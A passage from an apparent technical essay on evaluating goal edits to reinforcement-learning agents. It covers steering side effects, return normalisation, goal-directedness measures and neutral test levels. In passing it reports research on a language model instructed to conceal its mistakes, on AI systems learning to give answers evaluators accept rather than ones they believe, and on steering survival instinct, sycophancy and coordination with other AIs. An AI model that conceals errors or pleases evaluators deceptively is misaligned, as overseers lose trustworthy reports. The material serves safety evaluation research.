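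Features may also be shared because the agent uses the same information for several purposes. An agent that has only ever sought a red door might use the door's position both to plan its route and to keep track of where it is. If an edit replaced that position with the blue door's, the agent would have a new target but a false belief about its own location. The edit would have broken the shortcut the agent used to locate itself, rather than left the agent pursuing the old goal.

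*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for sharing. It compares 23 ways of steering language models, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning. On the smaller of the two models tested, some weak interventions slightly improved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Reversing the steering vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A vector and its reverse are equally long, so if steering only caused a general disturbance, both should have reduced accuracy. The result suggests that the steered concepts overlapped with whatever the model uses to answer exam questions.

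### Damage by kind of ability

If damage depends on which features an edit disturbs, it should be uneven, and the steering evaluations show that it is. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to conceal its mistakes, then tried to restore its honesty with three steering methods. Uniform steering added the same vector everywhere. The other two methods changed only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary. Target steering moved them to a fixed position on the honest side, and mirror steering moved them across the boundary by an amount that depended on their distance from it.

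The instruction had cut the model's honesty score from 93 to 24. The model normally scored 95 for coherence, which covers fluency, structure and grammar, and 82.2 on MMLU.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The methods differ by 2 points in coherence but by 13 on the exam. Someone reading the answers for fluency would have noticed a slight decline and missed a loss of about 16 points of knowledge under target steering. Herbster and colleagues had chosen settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, but this did little to protect the exam score.

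They trace the loss under target steering to a boundary that separates activations by more than honesty. Activations from ordinary exam questions fell on or near the dishonest side, so the method corrected inputs that had nothing wrong with them. Mirror steering moves activations near the boundary only slightly, which probably explains why it did less harm. It also restored less honesty, so part of its advantage may come from being a weaker edit.

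The damage depended on the edit as well as the method. When Herbster and colleagues steered the model towards compassion instead, uniform steering lowered the exam score by about 7 points, target steering by about 4 and mirror steering by almost nothing. At higher strengths, uniform steering lowered the score below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Yang and colleagues measured eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematics, general knowledge and bias. At the chosen strengths on the larger model, HyperSteer reduced relevance to the instruction by 0.44 points and fluency by 0.09, both on scales from 0 to 2. StepODESteer reduced them by 0.22 and 0.35. The average losses are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.28, although HyperSteer mainly made the text less relevant and StepODESteer reduced fluency more than relevance. A control vector computed from randomly shuffled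 examples reduced each score by less than 0.03.

The more abilities an average covers, the more it can hide a severe loss in one of them. The most effective activation method on that model had an average loss of 0.12 across the eleven measures, on a scale where 1 is a measure's full range. An edit that took one ability from perfect to zero and left the other ten unchanged would have an average loss of 0.09, so it would appear less damaging. Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of the methods often depended on the measure, though less so on the larger model. They suggest that the larger model can solve harder problems that draw on several abilities, so damage to any of those abilities lowers several scores.

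Damage can also depend on the setting. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages, HyperSteer's effect on the target concept in the smaller model hardly changed (0.79 against 0.80). But relevance loss more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.72, and fluency loss nearly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.45. Most of the other methods they compared across languages also lost more relevance outside English. An edited agent might likewise pursue its new goal just as often in unfamiliar levels but navigate them much less well.

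Edit A's 70% success rate on neutral levels could also be an average of uneven results. If half of those levels require a detour around a wall, Edit A might match the retrained agent's 92% on the open levels but reach only 48% on the others. The edited agent would have lost one skill, but its overall success rate would be the same as if it had become somewhat worse at everything.

### Errors that build up over an episode

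Unlike a language model answering an exam question, an agent acts many times, and each move affects what it observes next, so a small rise in its error rate per step can have a large effect. Suppose the original agent has a 0.1% chance per step of making a mistake it can't recover from, such as falling into a pit, and an edit raises this to 1%. The edit then lowers the chance of avoiding such a mistake for 20 steps from 98% to 82%, and for 200 steps from 82% to 13%.

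The error rate in this example is constant, so a longer episode only gives the agent more chances to fail. Errors *compound* if earlier mistakes also make later ones more likely. A clumsy move may take the agent to a part of the level it rarely visited in training, where its activations would be unusual even without the edit. Some agents also have a memory that carries activations from one step to the next, so the effects of the edit can accumulate inside the network.

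Many mistakes don't compound. An agent that takes a wrong turn in an open grid can usually recover with a few extra steps. Steering Poupart and colleagues' grid agent throughout each episode didn't lengthen its paths.

Herbster and colleagues provide some evidence of compounding, but it comes from conversations. Under uniform steering towards compassion, coherence declined over ten turns. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a single response rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, but stayed stable under mirror steering. A language model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one repetitive answer can make the next more likely to be repetitive. In five-turn conversations about honesty, all three methods preserved coherence, so repeated steering doesn't always lead to decline.

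### What errors to expect

If off-distribution activations are the main problem, failures should occur in many kinds of level with no obvious feature in common. They should be rare at low edit strengths and then increase quickly as the strength rises, and the agent should often reach neither door. The agent might still fail the same level every time, because the same observations produce the same activations.

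Damage to a shared feature should appear as the loss of one skill. For example, the agent might fail whenever it has to go round a wall but otherwise perform normally. Changing the direction of the edit, even at the same strength, should change which skill gets worse or by how much.

If errors compound, the failure rate per step should rise as an episode goes on. The designers need to measure that rate among the episodes still running, rather than compare short episodes with long ones, because a constant rate also produces more failures in longer episodes. They should also compare it with the retrained agent's rate on the same levels, since the episodes that last longest tend to be on the hardest levels, which could raise the rate even if errors don't compound. With a steering vector, they can test for compounding more directly by letting the unedited agent play the first 100 steps before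 switching the vector on. If the agent fails less often from then on than one that has had the vector on from the start, the earlier steered steps were contributing to the damage. They need neutral levels for this test, because on other levels the unedited agent would spend those 100 steps walking to the red door.

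## How should returns be normalised?

An edited agent that keeps part of its old goal still earns some return under the old objective, so the designers want to measure each agent under both objectives. They can't compare the two returns directly, because the size of a return depends on arbitrary choices in the reward function.

### Putting both objectives on one scale

Suppose the old objective pays 10 for reaching the red door and the new one pays 1 for reaching the blue door. The original agent would earn 9.3 per episode under the old objective and the retrained agent 0.90 under the new one, even though each reaches its own door about equally often. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number but doesn't change the best policy. The objectives may also differ in difficulty. If the blue doors are often behind walls, even an excellent agent will earn less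 under the blue-door objective.

The usual remedy is to rescale each return between two reference policies. If *G*(π) is the expected return of policy π under a stated objective, its *normalised return* is

*N*(π) = [*G*(π) − *G*(random)] / [*G*(reference) − *G*(random)].

On the normalised scale, a policy that moves at random scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Researchers commonly score Atari games this way, with an average human player as the reference, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. For an edited agent, the natural reference is the retrained agent under the new objective and the original agent under the old one.

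In the two-door example, both edits score (58 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.60 on the new goal. On the old goal, Edit A scores (12 − 10) / (93 − 10) = 0.02 and Edit B scores (36 − 10) / (93 − 10) = 0.31. The plain ratio 12/93, which doesn't subtract the random policy's return, would suggest that Edit A kept 13% of the old goal, even though random moves end at the red door in 10% of episodes.

### What the formula cancels

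Multiplying the reward by 10 makes every term in the formula ten times larger, so the score stays the same. The formula also cancels potential shaping, which designers use to speed up learning. They assign every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the door. Each move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding these rewards never changes which policies are best. Any other kind of addition can change which policies are best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

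Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the effect on the return. Over an episode of *T* steps, the extra rewards sum to

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀),

because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again on leaving. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. From a given starting state that is the same constant for every policy, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. It drops out only if the random policy, the reference and the edited agent all start from the same squares.

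Time-outs are a common source of error. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must also be zero in the state where a step limit cuts an episode off. Suppose the designers forget this, and the potential averages 0.5 where agents run out of time. Edit A, which times out in 30% of episodes, gains 0.15 per episode and Edit B only 0.03, while the random policy gains 0.40. The normalised scores become 0.53 and 0.26 instead of 0.60 each. The designers would have changed the objective without noticing. The edits would get exactly the same scores if the objective gave 1 for the blue door and −1 for the red one, because in both cases the return from a time-out is halfway between the returns from the two doors.

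The cancellation requires the return to use the same discount factor γ as the shaping, but researchers often report the undiscounted return. In that return, an agent loses a further (1 − γ)Φ(*s*) for every state it visits between the first and the last, so the total depends on its route.

A constant added to every step's reward doesn't cancel either if episodes vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that a constant *c* adds *c* times the episode's length to the return (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). In their example, an agent loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If each step earned 1 instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

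Suppose the two-door levels have a limit of 100 steps, and episodes last an average of 90 steps with random moves, 20 with the retrained agent, 45 with Edit A and 22 with Edit B.

| Reward per step | Edit A, new goal | Edit B, new goal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| +0.01 | 0.30 | −2.00 |

With the bonus, the random policy's average return is almost as high as that of the retrained agent, which finds the door (1.00 versus 1.10). Edit B's is only 0.80, because it reaches a door quickly and stops collecting the bonus.

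A constant bonus would be harmless in a discounted task that never ends. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the bonus is then equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of *c*/(γ − 1). This equivalence fails if episodes can end, because the potential would have to drop to zero at the end and so could not be constant.

The designers' simplest option is to train with whatever extra rewards help and leave them out of the test. They should keep a step penalty in the test only if they care how fast the agent gets to the door.

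### Reading the two scores together

Each agent now has a position on two axes.

| Agent | New goal | Old goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 0 |
| Original | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| Edit A | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Edit B | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The negative scores mean that each trained agent reaches the other agent's door less often than an agent moving at random would. A successfully edited agent should score close to the retrained agent.

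Only the old-goal score distinguishes the edits. On its own, though, it would make Edit A look like a near-complete success, because Edit A's score is close to the retrained agent's. An edit that left the agent moving at random would also score 0 on the old goal. Together, the scores show that Edit A removed nearly all of the old behaviour without fully producing the new one, and that the agent with Edit B still earns almost a third of what the original agent earned on the old goal.

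The rates at which an agent reaches each door still don't determine its competence. Suppose it aims at the blue door in a fraction *p* of episodes, at the red door in a fraction *q*, and at something else in the rest. When it aims at a door, it gets there with probability *k*, its competence. Ignoring lucky arrivals, it reaches the blue door with probability *pk* and the red door with probability *qk*. These two measurements can't determine all three unknowns. For Edit A, *pk* = 0.58 and *qk* = 0.12, which fits a clumsy agent that always aims at one of the doors (*k* = 0.70, *p* = 0.83, *q* = 0.17). The same values fit a flawless navigator (*k* = 1) that spends 30% of its episodes walking to a patch of blue wall. For Edit B, *k* must be at least 0.94, but only because nearly all of its episodes end at a door.

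An agent that stands still all day scores about −0.12 on both axes, whether the edit broke it or made it prefer standing still.

Even a perfect pair of scores might not reveal every difference in preferences. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state for the user. Likewise, an edited agent might rank the blue door first and the red door second, when the designers would rather it did nothing than go to the red door. It would match the retrained agent in every level where it could reach the blue door, but go to the red door when it couldn't.

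### Dividing by what the agent could have achieved

Gleave and colleagues also note that training an agent on a reward and watching what it does can't distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to optimise the right one. An edited agent's low score is ambiguous in the same way. One answer is to change the denominator to the return the agent could have earned with the skills it has.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this for language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they object that earlier measures mostly equated it with task performance. For an agent with policy π and capabilities *c*, their measure is

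GD = [*G*(π) − *G*(random)] / [*G*(best policy with capabilities *c*) − *G*(random)].

An agent that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if those capabilities are poor and it often fails. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the agent's capabilities.

The denominator is hard to determine because nobody can observe the best policy an agent is capable of. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by breaking a task into subtasks, testing the agent on each one separately, and simulating how an agent with those results would do on the whole task.

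Their tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment where a model picks up and stacks blocks. In the Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model's only job is to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. The simulation then runs as follows:

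1. Draw a set of block heights that the model faced in the full task, along with the tower height it achieved.
2. Add an error to each block's true height, drawn at random from the errors the model made in the separate test.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height. This is what the model would have achieved by measuring as carefully as it did in the separate test.
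4. Choose two blocks at random, and record their combined height as the baseline.

After 10,000 repetitions, the averages go into the formula.

Three harder tasks follow the same pattern. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the block heights in advance and must divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The subtasks are listing the possible divisions, working out the tower heights and picking the best option. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. In the Combined task, the model isn't given the heights, so it must measure the blocks as well.

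Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

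The measure also distinguished goal-directedness from skill. On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they executed their plans about as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, but it still fell well short of what it was capable of.

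One rival explanation is that language models do worse in longer conversations. To check this, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method is still useful because the problem it addresses remains. Arghal and colleagues used the newer GPT-OSS-20B and let it see the whole grid. They did this partly because language models, including frontier ones, navigated so badly with a partial view that it was hard to tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness.

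For the two-door agent, suppose comparisons at equal competence show that an agent that always aimed for the blue door could reach it in 66% of episodes with Edit A's skill and in 89% with Edit B's. Edit A then scores (58 − 10) / (66 − 10) = 0.86, and Edit B scores (58 − 10) / (89 − 10) = 0.61.

The ordinary normalised return equals this score multiplied by a measure of competence, the attainable return normalised against the retrained agent.

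| Agent | Attainable success | Competence | Goal-directedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 66% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Edit B | 89% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Edit A loses most of its score to clumsiness, and Edit B loses almost all of its score to the changed goal, as the pattern of door visits suggested.

The split between capability loss and goal change is only as accurate as the estimate of attainable success. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask needs less motivation than a long task, so a model will do its best on it. For an edited agent, the matching assumption is that it tries to reach the end of the corridor in the neutral levels. If its goal is actually to stand beside patches of blue wall, and the neutral levels contain some, then some of its failures there will come from its goal rather than a lack of ability. Its true attainable success might be 89%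 and its goal-directedness 0.61, but the designers would calculate 66% and 0.86, and so would try to repair its navigation.

The measure also covers only the goal that the experimenters specify. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which works against taking many measurements. In an edited agent, the obvious competing goal is the old one, but the designers can't identify it from a score of 0.61, so they still need the old-goal axis.

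Evaluations of edited agents should include runs that time out. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Doing the same for Edit A would remove most of the evidence of damage, since the agent reaches the blue door in 83% of the remaining episodes.

### When a normalised score misleads

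If the reference barely beats random moves, the denominator is small and the score is mostly noise. For example, if the blue door is two squares from the start, random moves might reach it in 85% of episodes and the retrained agent in 90%. An edited agent that succeeds in 80% would then score −1, and one that succeeds in 95% would score 2. If the retrained agent, by bad luck, had succeeded in only 84%, the denominator would be negative and the edited agent that succeeds in 80% would score 5. The designers should exclude such levels before testing the edits, or average the raw returns over all levels before dividing.

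Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Researchers often normalised Procgen scores by those of PPO, a standard training algorithm. Some of the resulting scores were extremely large, so a few games dominated the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

A weak reference inflates an edit's score. If the retrained agent had reached the blue door in only 60% of episodes, both edits would score 0.96. In the Atari games, where the reference is a human, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, which shows that a score can be far from a fraction of the best possible return. Scores also vary among good references. Five retrained agents reached the door in 81 to 92% of episodes, and each edit scores between 0.59 and 0.68 depending on which of them is the reference. It is better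 to divide by the group's average than by the result of whichever agent finished training first.

Easy levels hide damage. If the route to the door is short and straight, a clumsy edited agent may succeed as often as the retrained agent and get a normalised score of 1. The levels need to be hard enough that the retrained agent sometimes fails, but not so hard that it does little better than chance.

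An average over levels can hide the loss of one skill, just as an average over abilities can. Other common summaries can mislead in other ways. Suppose the designers test two further edits on 20 kinds of level. Edit C scores 1 on twelve and 0 on eight, while Edit D scores 0.6 on all 20, so both average 0.6.

| Summary | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 |
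| Interquartile mean | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Share of levels scoring above 0.5 | 60% | 100% |

The median is unaffected by complete failure on nearly half the levels. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Freak results have little effect on it, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to give a stable answer, so it works well for ranking algorithms but poorly for finding damage. If an edit wiped out one skill, so that the agent scored 0 on four of the 20 kinds of level and 1 on the others, the interquartile mean would still be perfect, because all four failures would be in the quarter dropped from the bottom.

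The last row of the table comes from a curve that Agarwal and colleagues call a performance profile, which gives the share of runs above every possible score. The curve would clearly show Edit C's failures, but not which levels they came from. With only 20 kinds of level, the designers can list the score for each instead.

### How uncertain is the score?

Agarwal and colleagues also examined how much published scores depend on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Median scores varied so much between small sets that the published ranking of two of the algorithms was probably reversed. A reliable median took roughly 50 to 100 runs.

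Since that is impractical for most people, they recommend reporting an interval from a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, one randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their tests, this worked well with about ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

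Everitt and colleagues later used the same method, drawing runs separately for three, four and five blocks. All the runs came from models that had already been trained, so the intervals include random variation in testing but not in training.

The uncertainty estimate should cover variation between agents and between episodes. Each bootstrap repetition should resample the original agents, keeping each one paired with its edited copy, then the retrained agents, and then the episodes within each kind of level. It should also recalculate the whole fraction, so that the estimate includes uncertainty about the reference. This procedure treats the kinds of level as fixed. Estimating how the edit would do on untried kinds requires resampling the kinds as well.

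Variation between episodes alone makes the scores quite uncertain. With 100 episodes per agent, and treating the denominator as exact, Edit A's old-goal score of 0.02 has an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.13. This range includes both no trace of the old goal and a modest remnant, so it would be wrong to report that the old goal has gone. To compare two edits, the designers should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because the separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Edit B's old-goal score is 0.29 higher than Edit A's, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.43, so 100 episodes are enough to show that these two agents differ.

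Finally, the designers should fix the edit strength before the final test. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the best score an algorithm reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. On the Atari games, which score a paper reported made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Trying ten edit strengths and reporting the best would inflate an edit's score in the same way, unless the designers choose the strength on one set of levels and measure the return on another.

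## Which tasks measure capability without measuring the goal?

The main evidence that Edit A damaged the agent is its 70% success rate on the neutral levels, compared with 92% for the retrained agent. This evidence is good only if the levels require the same skills as the real test and an agent has equally good reason to use those skills whichever door it prefers.

### What makes a level neutral

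A useful starting point comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They studied agents that learn a proxy goal instead of the true one, and they wanted to know which training levels could correct the mistake. They call a level *proxy non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For an edited agent, the old objective takes the place of the proxy and the new objective takes the place of the true goal. If Π_old(θ) and Π_new(θ) are the sets of policies that earn the highest expected return in level θ under each objective, the condition is

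Π_old(θ) ⊆ Π_new(θ).

The condition runs in only one direction because it was meant to show whether training in a level can correct an agent that pursues the proxy. In a level that meets the condition, training on the true goal never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly, so it can't correct the agent, whether or not the reverse also holds.

An agent's indifference can distort the result of a capability test. Suppose a wall seals off the blue door in a level, but the agent can reach the red one. Every policy earns zero under the blue-door objective, so every policy is optimal for it, including those that go to the red door. The level therefore meets the definition, but an agent that wants the blue door has no reason to move. Designers who counted reaching a door as success would mistake its indifference for incompetence.

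A level is neutral only if the condition holds both ways, so that Π_old(θ) = Π_new(θ). Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a similar situation goal-environment ambiguity. They discuss AI systems that learn to give the answers a human evaluator would accept instead of the answers the system believes. If the evaluator is always right during training, both habits earn full marks, so behaviour in training can't show which one the system has learned. This ambiguity is a serious problem for training, but a capability test depends on it because the score shouldn't vary with the agent's goal.

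| Level | Old-goal optimum also optimal for new goal? | New-goal optimum also optimal for old goal? | What failing to reach a door could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors at the end of one corridor | Yes | Yes | Lack of skill |
| Blue door sealed off | Yes | No | Lack of skill, or no interest in the red door |
| Red door sealed off | No | Yes | Lack of skill, or no interest in the blue door |
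| Both doors sealed off | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Doors in different places | No | No | Lack of skill, or some other goal |

The level with both doors sealed passes the two-sided test only because no policy can do better than any other. A neutral level must also be one where skill makes a difference.

Both versions of the definition also mention only optimal policies, but edited agents are rarely optimal. Suppose the old objective also gave a reward of 0.5 for stepping on a red mat halfway down the corridor. The best policy would be the same under both objectives, but an agent that reached the mat and got stuck would score 0.5 under the old objective and 0 under the new one. To avoid this, the two returns should be equal for every policy, or differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, which normalising removes. The corridor levels meet this condition if both objectives reward only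 reaching the end.

Some tasks can only come close to measuring capability without measuring the goal. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. The true goal rewards only opening chests, while the proxy also rewards collecting keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead to similar behaviour, but the proxy makes it worth collecting keys slightly too early, which delays opening the chests. The paper's definitions include a tolerance *C*, so a level counts as distinguishing the goals only if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than *C*. Designers could apply the same tolerance in both directions, as long as *C* is much smaller than the capability loss they hope to detect.

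### Ruling out incapacity

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such levels to check why their agents were failing. In their simplest environment, a mouse looks for cheese in a 13 × 13 maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". In the second environment, the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it, and the third has the keys and chests. They trained agents on mixtures of levels that stayed fixed during training. The share of levels in which the two goals conflict differed between mixtures, mostly from 0.001% to 10%. In the corner and key environments, agents kept pursuing the proxy until these conflict levels made up around 10% of the mixture. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent this.

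A low return on conflict levels could also have meant that the agents couldn't navigate them. The experimenters therefore tested every agent on 256 neutral levels, where the return was high. They also calculated each agent's return on 256 conflict levels under the proxy objective, which they had never used as a reward in training. The proxy return was high where the true return was low, so the agents could navigate the mazes in which they had missed the cheese. For the keys and chests, where a proxy return is hard to define, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The conflict levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected more than it can use.

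The proxy return is a stronger check than neutral levels because it comes from the levels where the agent failed. Using neutral levels requires assuming that skill carries over between the two sets of levels. But the proxy return requires a correct guess about what the agent is pursuing, which neutral levels don't need.

In another experiment, the same kind of test suggested that the agents lacked capability. An adversary chose training levels to make the agent's return as low as possible, and in the corner environment, levels where the cheese was out of reach soon made up about 80% of its collection. Agents trained this way did badly on both neutral and conflict levels, presumably because they rarely had a chance to earn a reward.

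Unreachable cheese also limits the score an agent can get on the tests. The level generator's randomly placed walls sealed off the cheese in about 18% of neutral levels but only about 7% of conflict levels, because walls block a corner more easily than an interior square. A perfect agent would succeed in at most about 82% of the neutral levels and 93% of the conflict levels, and someone comparing the raw scores might conclude that it was bad at navigating. In a small grid, the simplest remedy is to search for the shortest path to each door with a standard algorithm and discard levels where a door can't be reached.

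Another remedy is to measure *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent earned there. In an impossible level, every agent has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly used regret for training. In the minimax-regret approach, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of these levels even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels, if it can observe the whole level. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the share of conflict levels is ε or less.

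All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner environment when 1% of levels were conflict levels, where ordinary training failed. The most powerful version, which calculated regret exactly, did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of conflict levels tested. When the same method had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. Designers who can compute the best return could use the method to train reference agents that are less likely to have learned a proxy.

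### Building a set of neutral levels

The safest way to build neutral levels is to start from the test levels and remove only the conflict between the goals. For each test level, the designers can make a twin with the same walls, starting square and step limit, but with both doors where the blue door used to be. Reaching that spot counts as success. The twin shows whether the agent can make the journey that the new goal demands. (A second twin, with both doors at the red door's position, would do the same for the old goal.)

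The designers can then compare each failure with the agent's result on the twin level. In this invented example, each edited agent plays 100 test levels and their twins, once each.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Test levels where it missed the blue door | 42 | 42 |
| Of these, levels where it also failed the twin | 27 | 5 |
| Number expected if the failures were unrelated | 13 | 4 |

Edit A tends to fail the levels whose twins it also fails, so the routes to those blue doors are probably too hard for it. Edit B usually completes the same routes when both doors are at the end.

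Leaving out the red door to remove the conflict has the same flaw as sealing it off, because an agent that still wants the door may wander about looking for it. Brown and Young trained their agents with only one goal object in each maze, and some of the agents saw no other objects in training. The test mazes contained two objects, but the maze size, the agent's view and the step limit stayed the same. A shorter time limit or a larger maze therefore can't explain why an agent reached neither object. The agent may have been incompetent, or it may not have valued objects that were new to it.

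Agents can also do poorly on neutral levels because the levels are unfamiliar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did well on neutral levels, except for those trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Those agents did poorly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests because they had never seen any. If the two-door agents have never encountered two doors side by side, they may do poorly on the twins for the same reason. The designers should first test the original and the retrained agents on the twins. If both do well, the layout is familiar enough and the levels don't strongly favour either goal. If only the retrained agent does well, either scores on the levels depend on something about the doors or the retrained agent has had more practice.

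The doors should also look the same as they do in the test. In the cheese-and-dish environment, the agent observes a stack of grids, each marking the position of one thing. The experimenters marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one, which made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. When the dish appeared in only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust. A neutral level that made one door more conspicuous could therefore affect agents with different goals unequally.

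Finally, the set should cover many positions, because an average over a few convenient corridors would miss damage limited to certain positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 versions of one maze, moving only the cheese, and found some "blind spots", cheese positions that an agent couldn't handle even though it did well elsewhere.

### Component skills and whole tasks

A twin level is a whole task, in which the agent has to see the doors, plan a route and follow it, so if the agent fails, the designers know that something is wrong but not what. Tests of component skills reveal more about the cause. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) sorts the failures of language-model agents into five kinds: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping track of the situation and using common sense. If an edit damaged only one of these skills, the damage would show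 up clearly in a test of that skill, while a whole task would mix it with the other four.

Component tests can also miss damage that matters. If a task needs five skills that fail independently, a drop from 99% to 95% in each skill would look minor in five separate tests but would lower success on the whole task from 95% to 77%. An agent can also have every skill and fail to combine them, for example by planning a route correctly and then losing track of the plan while walking around an obstacle. Under Everitt and colleagues' method, which estimates attainable returns from subtasks, this failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness.

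Whole neutral tasks are useful for measuring how much competence the agent has lost, and component tests for finding where the loss occurred. In a maze, component tests still need doors, because the agent has no other reason to move. A straight corridor, one with a single bend and one with a pit in the middle would test walking, turning and avoiding hazards separately. Each corridor would end at both doors.

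### Capability budgets

Designers also need to decide how much capability loss to accept. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) sets a limit on the loss, called a *capability budget*, and looks for the edit that changes the target behaviour most without exceeding it. The largest achievable change at each budget forms what Raj calls the behaviour–capability frontier.

Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). He steered seven behaviours up and down in each model: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AIs. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each behaviour and model, he first chose the layer where steering worked best, without looking at capabilities. He then tried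 strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text).

If *L*ₖ(α) is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*, a strength α fits within budget ε when

minₖ *L*ₖ(α) ≥ −ε.

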